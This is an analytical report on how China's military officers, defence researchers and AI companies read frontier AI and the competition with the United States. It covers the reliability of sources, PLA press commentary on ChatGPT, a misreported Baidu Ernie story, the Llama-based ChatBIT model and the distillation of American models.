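# How China's military and scientists read frontier AI and the competition with the United States

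## Who speaks about AI in the Chinese military, and how outsiders read them

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party rather than the government. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, PLA officers, defence researchers and civilian scientists have written and spoken about each major advance in artificial intelligence (AI), discussing how fast the technology is moving, how far China is from the United States, and what China should do. Much of this writing is public, while the PLA's own AI programmes are mostly secret, so foreign governments and researchers rely on the published commentary. How far they can trust it depends on who wrote it, for whom, and with whose permission.

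"Large model" is the usual Chinese term for the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust by training on huge amounts of text, images and computer code until the model can answer questions, write programs or carry out a string of tasks. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. An army can use such a model on a closed network, where the developer can't see how it is used. Compute is the chips and computing time needed to train and run a model. Wang Hsiu-wen's (王) study for a Taiwanese defence institute, *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, cites a Chinese count of 3,755 large models released worldwide by July 2025, 1,509 of them from Chinese companies. That total counts a small specialised model the same as the strongest one. Most of the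 argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI.

### Institutions and their authority

The Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA, and its statements on military AI carry the most authority. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the Joint Staff Department, Liu Zhenli, and by October General Zhang Shengmin was the only member left besides Xi, as ABC News reported in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). That leaves the commission without an experienced operational commander, because Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline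 inspection and has never commanded troops in the field, according to Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

PLA Daily is the CMC's official newspaper, owned and run by the commission's Political Work Department. It dates from 1956, according to USC Libraries' *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily)*, and both soldiers and scholars read it. Many of its theory articles come from three institutions. The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's leading research institution, reports to the CMC and works on strategy and doctrine. The National Defense University (NDU) teaches senior commanders. The National University of Defense Technology, also directly under the CMC, trains and employs engineers. None of the three can give orders to units, but an AMS text that other departments have cleared comes close to doctrine. In *Battlefield Singularity*, an early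 study of PLA thinking on AI, Kania (2017) expected technical officers and operational commanders to differ in how well they understood the technology and how much they wanted it, so it is worth checking what post an author holds before considering the argument.

Defence companies know what they can build, but they are also selling it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI-related contract from the PLA. Of the fifteen that won the most, eleven were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group and China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation were among the leaders.

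Civilian academicians, the members of China's national academies of sciences and engineering, have prestige, and the government often listens to them. "Civilian" can be a loose description. Kania cites Li Deyi, who chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and held posts at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He was also a PLA major general and had been deputy director of an institute that helped develop the army's integrated command platform. The heads of AI laboratories have no military authority, but they know models and chips first-hand and occasionally influence policy. Li Yanhong, who runs the internet company Baidu, was calling for a national "China Brain" plan by 2015, and Kania thought later state plans might partly reflect such lobbying.

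### Intelligentization and its dates

Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) is the PLA's word for building AI into its weapons, command and operations. It is the last of three stages of military development. In the first, mechanization, machines replaced human strength, and armies measured themselves by the range, mobility and firepower of their tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization, from the 1990s, linked those platforms through sensors and networks, and collecting information and denying it to the enemy became the way to win. Intelligentization adds software that takes over some of the thinking. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) quotes one of the few Chinese definitions it found, which describes using AI to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who work at the American research organisation CNA, read 52 articles from the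 Chinese press of 2017 to 2020. Of these, 31 discussed data, algorithms or computing power, which the Chinese writers treat as the foundations of the new kind of war.

In 2020 the defence ministry said the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and made significant progress in informatization, so it was starting the third stage, intelligentization, before it had finished the second. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no consensus definition of intelligentization three years after Xi had called on the PLA to speed it up, and Bassler and Noon's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021) found neither a definition nor a formal plan. Intelligentization appealed to PLA strategists because the PLA had come late to informatization, and they both feared a second "generational gap" with the Americans and saw a chance to skip ahead.

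Official planning has three target dates. The first is 2027, the PLA's centenary. The party's 2020 planning proposals also called for faster work towards that date on a "mechanized, informationized and smart military", in the wording of Xinhua's *China to accelerate modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020). The party wants modernization basically complete by 2035 and a "world-class" force by mid-century. Xi returned to the schedule in July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reported that he asked for the 2027 goals to be met on time and for "decisive progress" towards the next, and told the PLA to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xi said "gradually" and set no date there for an intelligentized army, though foreign commentary often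 reads 2027 as a deadline for everything.

Chinese strategists were interested in AI before large models existed. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a Chinese board game with too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. According to Kania, the match set off high-level seminars in the PLA. One Chinese commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander, and influential strategists concluded that a machine might one day weigh options as a commander must. Some imagined a battlefield "singularity", the point at which human minds can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. The analogy is weaker than it looks because Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, while an enemy in war hides what he can. Other Chinese writers warned at the time that AI was not "all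 powerful". Still, the match set a precedent for Chinese officers to draw lessons about war from a foreign civilian laboratory's public demonstration.

### A ladder of evidence

The published material ranges from statements that commit the whole institution to remarks that commit nobody. The more authoritative material tends to have less technical detail.

Leaders' speeches, such as Xi's July remarks, and party plans are the most authoritative sources. CSET's introduction to its translation of the party proposal for the 2026–2030 five-year plan calls the proposal "highly authoritative"; the national legislature was then to develop it into a detailed outline. Such texts show priorities, and a change in their wording can shift budgets, but they reveal almost nothing about what the PLA is building or whether it works. Defence white papers are nearly as authoritative, but the analyst Chang points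 out that their chief editor and publisher is the State Council Information Office, a government publicity body, and not the defence ministry, as foreigners tend to assume. Peter Mattis, a PLA specialist, still recommends them for terms, concepts and policies, reasoning that useful propaganda has to contain some truth, but not for the PLA's capabilities (his full advice is in *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, War on the Rocks, 2015).

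Authorised newspaper commentary ranks below them. In a typical piece, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (PLA Daily, 24 November 2026), Zhang Guangshan (张) and Meng Guangteng (孟) argue that understanding a battle is passing from the commander's brain to a combination of people and machines. In their account, algorithms filter the noise from an overload of data and rank the options by probability. The commander can use a large model to compare the situation with past wars and exercises, and picks a plan that is good enough in the time available instead of searching for the best one. If the enemy knocks out a headquarters, the remaining posts share what they know and carry on. Zhang and Meng write much of this in the present tense, as if such systems were already in use.

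Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles by keyword, and treats what the newspaper keeps repeating, for instance that a human commander must decide, as a position the institution has authorised and declined to revise. He takes this repetition as evidence of commitment, and makes no claim about what officers privately believe. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, is more cautious, writing that apart from factual news, most published views on tactics are "just opinions". The two judgments are compatible, because a single article shows only that editors would print an idea, while hundreds over eight years show an institutional position. The press can carry both sides of a question the leadership has not settled. Most of the writers whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan read wanted humans to stay in command, and a minority expected machines to replace them completely. The same articles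 contained little engineering detail, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that they may not reflect the technology the PLA is actually developing.

Military journals give more detail. In the summer of 2026 Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, that the army had to collect enormous quantities of combat data, use algorithms to draw up the best plans and automate decisions in real time. Sizov (Сизов, 2026) describes Zhu's article and another from the same issue, by scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology, in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*. Such papers show what senior specialists are asking for, but their proposals would still have to be approved and then turned into working systems. The demand for more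 data suggests that the PLA does not yet have enough. Experts also admit to problems in journals, and CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* uses these articles to list their worries about data, sensors, testing and network security.

Patents and tenders are less rhetorical because they are written to get something specific. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted bids, especially from companies that had never worked for it, so it had to spell out what it was looking for. The requests are therefore good evidence of demand, but they don't show whether the winning bidders delivered. The collection leaves out everything classified and contains no major weapons system. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which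 suggests they were for experiments. Patents have a similar limit. Kania found one for a system that lets a single operator control several drones, which shows that an idea about human supervision had reached engineers, but not whether any unit operates drones that way.

Blog posts, social media columns and interviews rank lowest. The PLA uses its own social media brand, Jun Zhengping Studio, to reach the general public. Retired officers and military academics give interviews freely, and Mattis complains that English-language reports quote them more than they quote serving commanders. An interview with the head of an AI laboratory can be the best available source on chips or training costs, but the speaker is also addressing investors, customers and regulators, and does not speak for the army. Analysts often combine sources from several levels. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study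 of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, draws on press articles, research papers, patents and procurement records, with a warning that they do not necessarily represent official policy.

### Censorship, persuasion and translation

Nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorisation, and limits on what can be published elsewhere have been tightening. Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #1* (2025) reported new rules against leaks of military information. The tenders that Probasco and colleagues collected are sensitive and no longer online, so the study cites none of them individually, and other researchers cannot easily check its reading. Officers who publish in 2026 also do so during a purge, which probably makes them more careful, though outsiders cannot measure by how much. Gaps are therefore hard to interpret, and Lim warns against taking the newspaper's silence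 on a subject as proof that the institution has missed it. Censorship still leaves material to study. An army that wants to run fast, coordinated operations has to discuss equipment and tactics where its own officers can read about them, as Mattis argues, and Zhang (2023), in *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!*, describes the military press as teaching material for the force.

Much of the writing also aims to persuade. Kania expected the PLA's services to cite intelligentization when competing for money, and an officer who wants a programme funded has good reason to describe the American lead as large and growing. Other texts are meant to deter foreigners. Mattis adds that PLA publications often do not distinguish the capabilities the force has from those it wants. Writers may also change small facts to suit an argument. In April 2023 a columnist for Jun Zhengping Studio wrote that Reuters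 had "released" thirty deepfake videos during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. Reuters had in fact identified the videos and reported on them. Other Chinese outlets had the story right, and Zhang suspected that the change was deliberate. She also notes that in one article, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology attributed several methods of manipulating opinion to what "foreign militaries believe", without specifying whether the PLA expects to face these methods or hopes to use them.

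Translation further narrows what outsiders see. The best-known case is *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book in which two Chinese colonels gave their own views. Mattis takes it as a sign that an analyst is not credible if they prefer this book to *The Science of Military Strategy*, which 35 AMS researchers wrote and coordinated with the relevant PLA departments. Xinhua's English report on Xi's July 2026 remarks leaves out a closing passage on "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities" that appears in its fuller Chinese account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026). In that passage, Xi tells civilian ministries and local governments to support the building of the armed forces. This is close to what foreigners know as military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies. English terms also vary. The "smart military" of Xinhua's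 2020 English and the "intelligent military system" of 2026 both come from *zhinenghua*, but a reader who searches English texts for "intelligentization" will find neither. Probasco and colleagues used a language model to translate their 9,000 documents, then went back to the Chinese originals for the ones they analysed.

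## ChatGPT in the military press, 2023

PLA Daily was running articles about ChatGPT by 21 March 2023, less than four months after the chatbot's release. Hu Xiaofeng asked in a headline that day how readers should view it, and two AMS researchers followed on 4 April. The article that foreigners noticed was published on 13 April and written by Mao Weihao, a lecturer at the Army Command College in Nanjing. *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*, by Zhang Tong in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, wrongly said that the Chinese armed forces had never before discussed the technology in public, though Hu had done so three weeks earlier.

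Mao thought ChatGPT was more human-like than earlier AI and could be useful in both peace and war. In peacetime it could help intelligence analysts find valuable information in the mass of material on the internet. In wartime it could merge battlefield reports into a single account of the situation, saving staff officers time and helping them plan. Judging by Recorded Future's summaries of the two articles, Hu had similar expectations. He wrote that processing battlefield information in bulk would greatly improve commanders' decisions. Both were predicting how a commercial chatbot could be used, not reporting on a PLA system.

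Mao also discussed AI's general weaknesses and suggested that human inventiveness could give an army the edge over it. The AMS researchers, Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan, warned that such a machine might fail or escape control. They added that ChatGPT reasoned far better in English than in Chinese, which by their account made up only 0.1 per cent of its training text. In November 2023 a team of intelligence specialists at an AMS information centre complained that nobody had built a model for defence intelligence, that suitable training text was scarce, and that state secrets were hard to use for training. In *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control* (2024), Sun Yazhou and colleagues at the same centre concluded that these tools could improve a command system's intelligence enormously or lead it into catastrophe.

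### Seven areas of use

The fullest foreign survey of this writing is *China's ChatGPT War*, published in August 2023 by Josh Baughman, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. It sorts the uses he found in PLA media into seven areas. *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, summarises them.

The first was human-machine interaction. Because a large model handles both ordinary language and computer code, an officer could query large amounts of data in plain language. PLA writers imagined such a model developing into a joint combat system that plans tasks, assigns objectives and strikes targets. In decision-making, they expected a model to help a commander choose the best plan faster, and to help isolated troops act without waiting for headquarters. In network warfare, a model could write malicious code, build fake websites and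 write phishing messages tailored to particular victims. Some thought these attacks would become so sophisticated that only another AI could stop them.

The fourth area was the "cognitive domain", where a model would mass-produce fake news, pictures and videos to confuse the public. The remaining uses were more routine. In logistics, a model could plan supply routes, manage warehouses and predict what units would need. In space, it could monitor the health of satellites and help engineers design rockets. For training, PLA writers wanted to describe a battle in simple language and have the model build the simulation, an attractive idea for a force without recent combat experience.

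The seven headings are Baughman's, and they cover tasks that vary widely in difficulty. ChatGPT could already draft a phishing message in 2023, but a system that directed strikes would have needed sensors, secure networks, weapons and a great deal of testing.

PLA writers acknowledged that the available data was poor and hard to interpret. They wanted more professional users to try the systems and insisted on keeping a human involved. Baughman saw further obstacles in American chip controls, corruption in state funding and censorship. China's rules for generative AI require it to "adhere to the socialist core values", and he repeated a Chinese chief executive's joke that the country's models can't count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen protests of 1989. He did not expect censorship to affect engineering work much.

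### Cognitive warfare

Cognitive warfare is the attempt to change what an adversary's voters, soldiers or leaders believe and how they make decisions. Mao suggested that ChatGPT might serve this purpose by quickly analysing public sentiment and composing false statements to unsettle people. Over time, he argued, it could damage a government's image, divide a society and even help to overthrow the state. He linked this to Sun Tzu's ideal of "subduing the enemy without fighting".

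Three researchers at the National University of Defense Technology described a procedure for influencing people in PLA Daily on 21 March. An algorithm profiles people using data on their habits, finances and contacts, groups similar people, and sends each group material chosen to influence it. It then uses the targets' behaviour to measure whether the material worked, and adjusts the profiles and the next batch. Most of this is ordinary online advertising technology, and none of it depends on a chatbot. With a large model, the system could also cheaply write a different message for each group.

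Chen and Xu were more concerned with defence. They argued that whoever builds a model controls the attitudes in its answers by choosing the training data. They also thought that a free and friendly assistant gains people's trust, so they confide in it and stop noticing its slant. They compared this with the early internet, when, they said, American companies offered cheap or free products until users everywhere depended on them. They wanted China to protect its data and develop strong products of its own. Others wrote about attack, including Wang Ligong and He Bing, who on 9 May advised propagandists to get their version of an event out first, study what an audience already feels, and mix truth with falsehood until an enemy could not check what they said. Their article mentions ChatGPT only briefly, as a sign of how technology is changing the field, and most of their advice would also work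 for newspapers or radio.

Irene Zhang, who translated these articles, found the PLA press "quite preoccupied" with the subject. One likely reason is that propaganda and loyalty were the writers' profession. Chen and Xu worked at the academy's Political Work Research Institute, and PLA Daily belongs to the department in charge of political work. The party has also long feared "colour revolutions", uprisings that it believes foreigners encourage through the media. Persuasion was also the military use that needed the least new equipment, since ChatGPT already produced fluent text. Civilian party writers saw the same opportunity. South China Morning Post's *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’* covers an article in the Central Party School's newspaper that urged propaganda officials to use such tools to "guide international discourse".

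American analysts took the threat seriously. Baughman said mass-producing fake content was "something they can do today". In September 2023, The Washington Times (2023) reported a warning from RAND, an American research organisation, that generative AI would be especially well suited to the large, long-term social media campaigns the PLA wanted to run. These were judgments about what the PLA could and wanted to do, not evidence that it had run such a campaign.

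### Pace and the American lead

The military writers agreed that AI was moving fast and that Americans were ahead. Wang and He wrote that ChatGPT had drawn global attention because AI was profoundly changing the world, and that the PLA should keep up. Chen and Xu treated America's "early advantage" in generative AI as a fact. Wang Wenbo, a columnist for Jun Zhengping Studio, gave the strongest warning. He recalled the Japanese invasion of 1937, blamed China's weakness then on having missed the age of engines and generators, and wrote that a country that falls behind by a technological "generation gap" will inevitably be beaten.

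The writers Irene Zhang translated presented that gap mainly as a political danger, and none of the translated passages measures it in months, chips or test scores. Their evidence about American military use was thin. Mao wrote that the US military was concentrating on the same language technology for its Joint All-Domain Command and Control concept, a plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. His evidence was a RAND report that suggested ways the military might use AI, published in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

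Civilians were less united than the army writers about the pace of change. In February an expert told China Daily that ChatGPT was "high-tech progress, not a revolution" and advised against panic. In June Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, suggested at a Beijing conference that it would bring a "new industrial revolution". Scholars at Huaqiao University argued in *A Reshaped World?* that leadership in AI would help decide how power is distributed among states, because the leader sets standards, raises productivity and controls information. Their view was close to the army writers' but drew more on economics. Chinese companies had an incentive to say the gap was closing. In October, months after a weak launch of its chatbot Ernie had disappointed investors, Baidu claimed that Ernie was as good as ChatGPT (Fortune, *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT*,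 2023).

Foreign readers added conclusions of their own. Irene Zhang wrote that Mao "clearly implies" the United States will use its lead for cognitive warfare. This is a fair reading, since he turns straight to the American military, but he does not name the attacker in the passage she translated. Baughman concluded that the PLA "most certainly wants to be the first mover" on the battlefield, once it can trust the technology. PLA slogans about seizing the "commanding heights" support his conclusion, but such slogans are a weak guide to what the leadership has decided to fund. The Washington Times (2023), reporting on his study, went further and wrote that the PLA had "disclosed work on" systems like ChatGPT, when Baughman had collected press articles about what such systems might do.

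### The report about Baidu's Ernie

A much more expensive misreading followed in January 2024. The misread paper, by Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University, had appeared in the December 2023 issue of the journal *Command Control & Simulation*. The university belonged to the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare. On 12 January the South China Morning Post's *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* presented the paper as work on an experimental military AI. According to the article, the system turned sensor data and front-line reports into words or images, passed them to two commercial models, Ernie and Spark (from the Chinese company iFlyTek), and wrote its own follow-up prompts, all "completely free of human involvement". The first version of the article said the laboratory had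 "forged a physical link" with the two models.

Baidu replied the next day that it had no partnership with the university and did not know about the project, and that if the researchers had used its model, they would have used the public version. Its shares still fell 11.5 per cent in Hong Kong on Monday 15 January, their worst drop since 2022, which cut its market value by about 36 billion Hong Kong dollars. The Associated Press reported that investors feared Washington might sanction Baidu as it had Huawei. The newspaper replaced the "physical link" with a statement that the laboratory had "tested its AI system on" the two models, but did not tell readers about the change until that evening.

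The newsletter Pekingnology then compared the story with the Chinese original in *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, and found three prompts and three answers. The researchers first gave Ernie a list of Libyan missile units and American aircraft and asked how the Americans would attack and what route their reconnaissance flights would take. The newspaper had placed this scenario in 2011, but the aircraft and targets are those of the American strikes of 1986. Ernie's printed answer divided the aircraft among tasks but gave no route. The researchers next asked how Libya should respond if it learned of the plan. Ernie suggested protecting Tripoli and Benghazi, firing at the aircraft carriers, jamming the enemy's electronics and seeking help from Russia, which in 1986 was still part of the Soviet Union.

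For the third prompt, the researchers showed Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked what the American-led coalition would do next. Spark answered that some units would advance on Basra and the others on Hafar al-Batin. They counted this as progress because the predictions had become more specific. But Hafar al-Batin is in Saudi Arabia, on the coalition's side of the front. A correct answer would not have meant much in any of the three cases either, because the models' training data probably included accounts of these famous battles.

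Pekingnology traced the newspaper's errors to particular passages. The research paper proposed a "situation awareness agent", a program that would use a large model as its memory and predict how a battle might develop. The paper calls this a preliminary idea. The claim about human involvement came from the word *quanzidong* in a description of the proposed method. Pekingnology argues for translating it as "of its own volition", which seems strained, because the word normally means "fully automatic". The stronger objection is that the sentence describes the method the researchers proposed, not what they did. The "detailed military map" that the newspaper credited to the military AI matched two maps that were already public, and the paper itself says the map came from a classic battle.

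The reporter's story had some basis. The researchers worked for the PLA, used commercial models and called their three prompts "experiments". A passage introducing one of them has the agent describing the battlefield, as though the agent already existed. Pekingnology can establish what this paper documents, but not what else the university was building or whether Baidu had other military customers. Global Times' *Baidu strongly denies rumor of link* (2024) quoted experts who blamed Western media for relying on "non-authoritative sources". That criticism is misplaced, because the source was a genuine paper by military researchers, and a careful reader could have learned from it exactly what they had done. Outlets that didn't check passed the error on. iHLS's *China's New AI Model Predicts Movements on the Battlefield* repeated the claim that the process ran without human involvement, citing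 another website's version of the story. Anyone using Chinese technical papers as evidence has to separate the system the researchers propose from the one they ran, and the quickest way is to look at the inputs and outputs.

### What came of the expectations

DataExa, a company in the southern city of Xiamen, began selling a military language model called Tianji in 2023. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from China: Technosphere, describes it as the country's first. Tianji answers military questions, plans missions, allocates forces, optimises operations and compiles intelligence, which covers much of Baughman's list. One sample question is which radars the aircraft carrier USS George Washington has. Customers can choose versions from 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters, and the largest seems to need only six of Huawei's Ascend chips, few enough for a closed military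 site. But this describes the product as of 2026, when it can work with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so it shows little about what buyers got in 2023.

DataExa lists the PLA's main services and several departments of the Central Military Commission among its customers. It also claims that Tianji sped up one joint operations centre so that it could assess a threat, assign targets and assess the damage in eight seconds. These steps make up most of a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Few weapons could reach a target in that time, so the figure presumably covers only the computing, perhaps in a simulation. A procurement record is better evidence than the company's publicity, but it shows only that DataExa sold a training platform built on a large model to a customer in Changsha, possibly the National University of Defense Technology.

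Mao's peacetime forecast held up best. By June 2025 Recorded Future judged that the PLA had probably bought generative AI for open-source intelligence work, and had designed systems to write reports from public material and process satellite images. It was unclear how well they worked. There were also at least prototypes for decision-making. In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues describe a command-support system from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. They report that it did well at understanding military language in specific tasks, and they extended it to instructing crewed and uncrewed platforms.

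In August 2024 two writers in PLA Daily argued that large models could not replace fresh intelligence because, like encyclopaedias, they contain only what was in their training data. That objection applies less to newer models that can search databases and operate other software, although somebody still has to collect the intelligence. In March 2026 DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the autonomous AI agent OpenClaw.

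Chen and Xu's warning about American models did not stop other researchers at their own academy from using one. In June 2024, AMS researchers published a model known as ChatBIT, which they had built on Meta's Llama for military intelligence. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) examined the system that November.

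## Military tools built from American models

ChatBIT was less of an army project than the coverage suggested. Zhang Huaping and colleagues (2024) described the model in *大语言模型驱动的开源情报认知*, an article in a journal of the National University of Defense Technology. Only two of the paper's six authors, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at the AMS. Zhang, the lead author, and two others were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, a university with long-standing defence ties whose initials probably gave the model its name. The sixth was at Minzu University. Beijing's natural science foundation funded the work.

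The team wanted to use large models for open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from news, websites and other public material. Existing models "hallucinated" badly, producing false statements in confident prose, and the team thought this made them unfit for direct military use. To address this, the team took an existing model and trained it further on military material.

### Adapting Llama

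The team built ChatBIT on LLaMA-13B, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama, an open-weight model. Pomfret and Pang (2024) called the base model Llama 2 in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the Reuters story that made ChatBIT known abroad. But they dated its release to February 2023, when the first Llama came out, and the Chinese abstract also names the first Llama.

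Meta had trained LLaMA-13B on about a trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments. The Chinese team collected about 100,000 records of military dialogue online and used them to fine-tune the model. In fine-tuning, the model predicts the recorded answer to each question one token at a time, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer slightly more likely.

Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper when he describes low-rank adaptation, a cheap way of doing this. Suppose one of the model's tables of parameters, W, has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves W as it is and trains two thin tables, B with 5,000 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 5,000 columns. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. Training adjusts only 80,000 numbers, so a university laboratory can afford it.

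Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT was built on Llama, which had already been trained on a trillion tokens, and 100,000 records is a normal amount for fine-tuning. Still, her doubt about what the researchers had achieved was reasonable, because that much dialogue can teach a model military vocabulary and the form of a good answer, but it adds few new facts and does not stop the model from making things up.

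### The figure of 90 per cent

A comparison of a different model, Vicuna-13B, with ChatGPT is the source of the claim, often made in news reports, that ChatBIT was about 90 per cent as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group from four American universities and one in Abu Dhabi, released Vicuna-13B, a chatbot also built on Llama, in March 2023. They put 80 questions to several chatbots and had GPT-4 grade each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92 per cent of ChatGPT's 693. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code.

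GPT-4 scored the answers, and ChatGPT was the baseline. But Cheung wrote that Vicuna had allegedly reached about 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance, and Pomfret and Pang likewise said ChatBIT had outperformed models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. Tom's Hardware then attributed the 90 per cent figure to ChatBIT itself.

In their abstract, Zhang Huaping and colleagues compare ChatBIT only with Vicuna. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer written in advance. They are normally reported on a scale of 100, so these are small gains. Neither measure checks whether a statement is true, and an answer that copies the reference except for one wrong date scores very well. The scores are therefore poor evidence of whether the project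 reduced false statements, which was its purpose.

In one of the paper's examples, ChatBIT answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory in a way Cheung calls comprehensive and accurate, while Vicuna got it wrong. In another, ChatBIT explained in more depth a Chinese term for how much a weapon adds to combat power. Such results are to be expected after extra training on the subject. The researchers hoped to extend the model to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but they did not say whether any unit was using it. Cheung reports that they considered it ready for deployment, but the evidence for that is thin.

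Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Pomfret and Pang that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta's terms ban military use and espionage. The company also said the version in question was outdated, according to TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications*. Both replies were true, but they changed little because Meta cannot recall files that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that runs an online service can close a customer's account.

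Defence companies also used Llama. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, the state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in simulated air combat to help choose how an aircraft should jam enemy radar, while a second program made the rapid adjustments. Cheung reports that the combination raised the score in their simulation by about 25 to 31 per cent. The researchers designed the scoring themselves, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the system would work against real radars. At Norinco, the state arms maker, researchers tried using a larger Llama 2 model to control simulated troops in exercises.

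These users also complained that Llama's training text was too general for military or police work and contained too little Chinese. Cui and colleagues, who built the Armed Police's Aiwu system, nevertheless began their paper by naming ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama as the kind of technology that could make intelligent command possible. They treated the American models as a technical starting point. To argue for a Chinese programme, they noted that the Pentagon had put ChatGPT on a technology watch list and set up a task force on generative AI.

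### How distillation works

The Vicuna Team had made their chatbot for about $300 by fine-tuning Llama on some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. This is a form of distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for recognising images and speech, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

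The original method trains the student on the probability the teacher gives each possible answer, not just on the teacher's top answer. For example, a large teacher model shown a photograph of a lorry might give "lorry" a probability of 0.70, "bus" 0.25 and "bicycle" 0.05. The student gives its own probabilities, q, and training reduces the sum −Σ p log q, where p stands for the teacher's probabilities. A student that matches the teacher exactly gets 0.75 (with natural logarithms), while one that swaps the probabilities for "bus" and "bicycle" gets 1.07, which is worse. Training on an ordinary label, which only identifies the picture as a lorry, would score both students the same because both give "lorry" 0.70. With the teacher's probabilities, the student also learns that lorries look more like buses than like bicycles.

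Outside users of a commercial chatbot can usually see its text but not its probabilities, so they distil it by collecting its answers. For example, a supply depot might want to sort incoming messages into urgent and routine on a computer with no internet connection. Its programmers could collect 10,000 typical messages that contain no secrets and ask a strong online model to label each one and explain why. They would check the answers, discard the bad ones, and fine-tune a small open-weight model to produce the remaining labels and explanations from the same messages. They would then test the small model on new messages labelled by people and install it. The depot would no longer need the online model. The small model is private and costs little to run, but it is trained for one narrow task and may repeat the online model's mistakes.

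In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University similarly selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems step by step, and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual training examples to improve a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a second Reuters investigation, which covered more than 300 Chinese documents and appeared in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the output of one expensive query.

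American companies routinely distil their own models. Google makes its faster and cheaper Gemini Flash models this way, and Toner says academics commonly distil commercial models for research, which the industry largely accepts as long as they don't build a competing product. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing products in their terms.

### The military papers

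At the end of July 2026, Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents that showed defence and security researchers using distillation. Cheung, at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked those papers and found about two dozen more military cases (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

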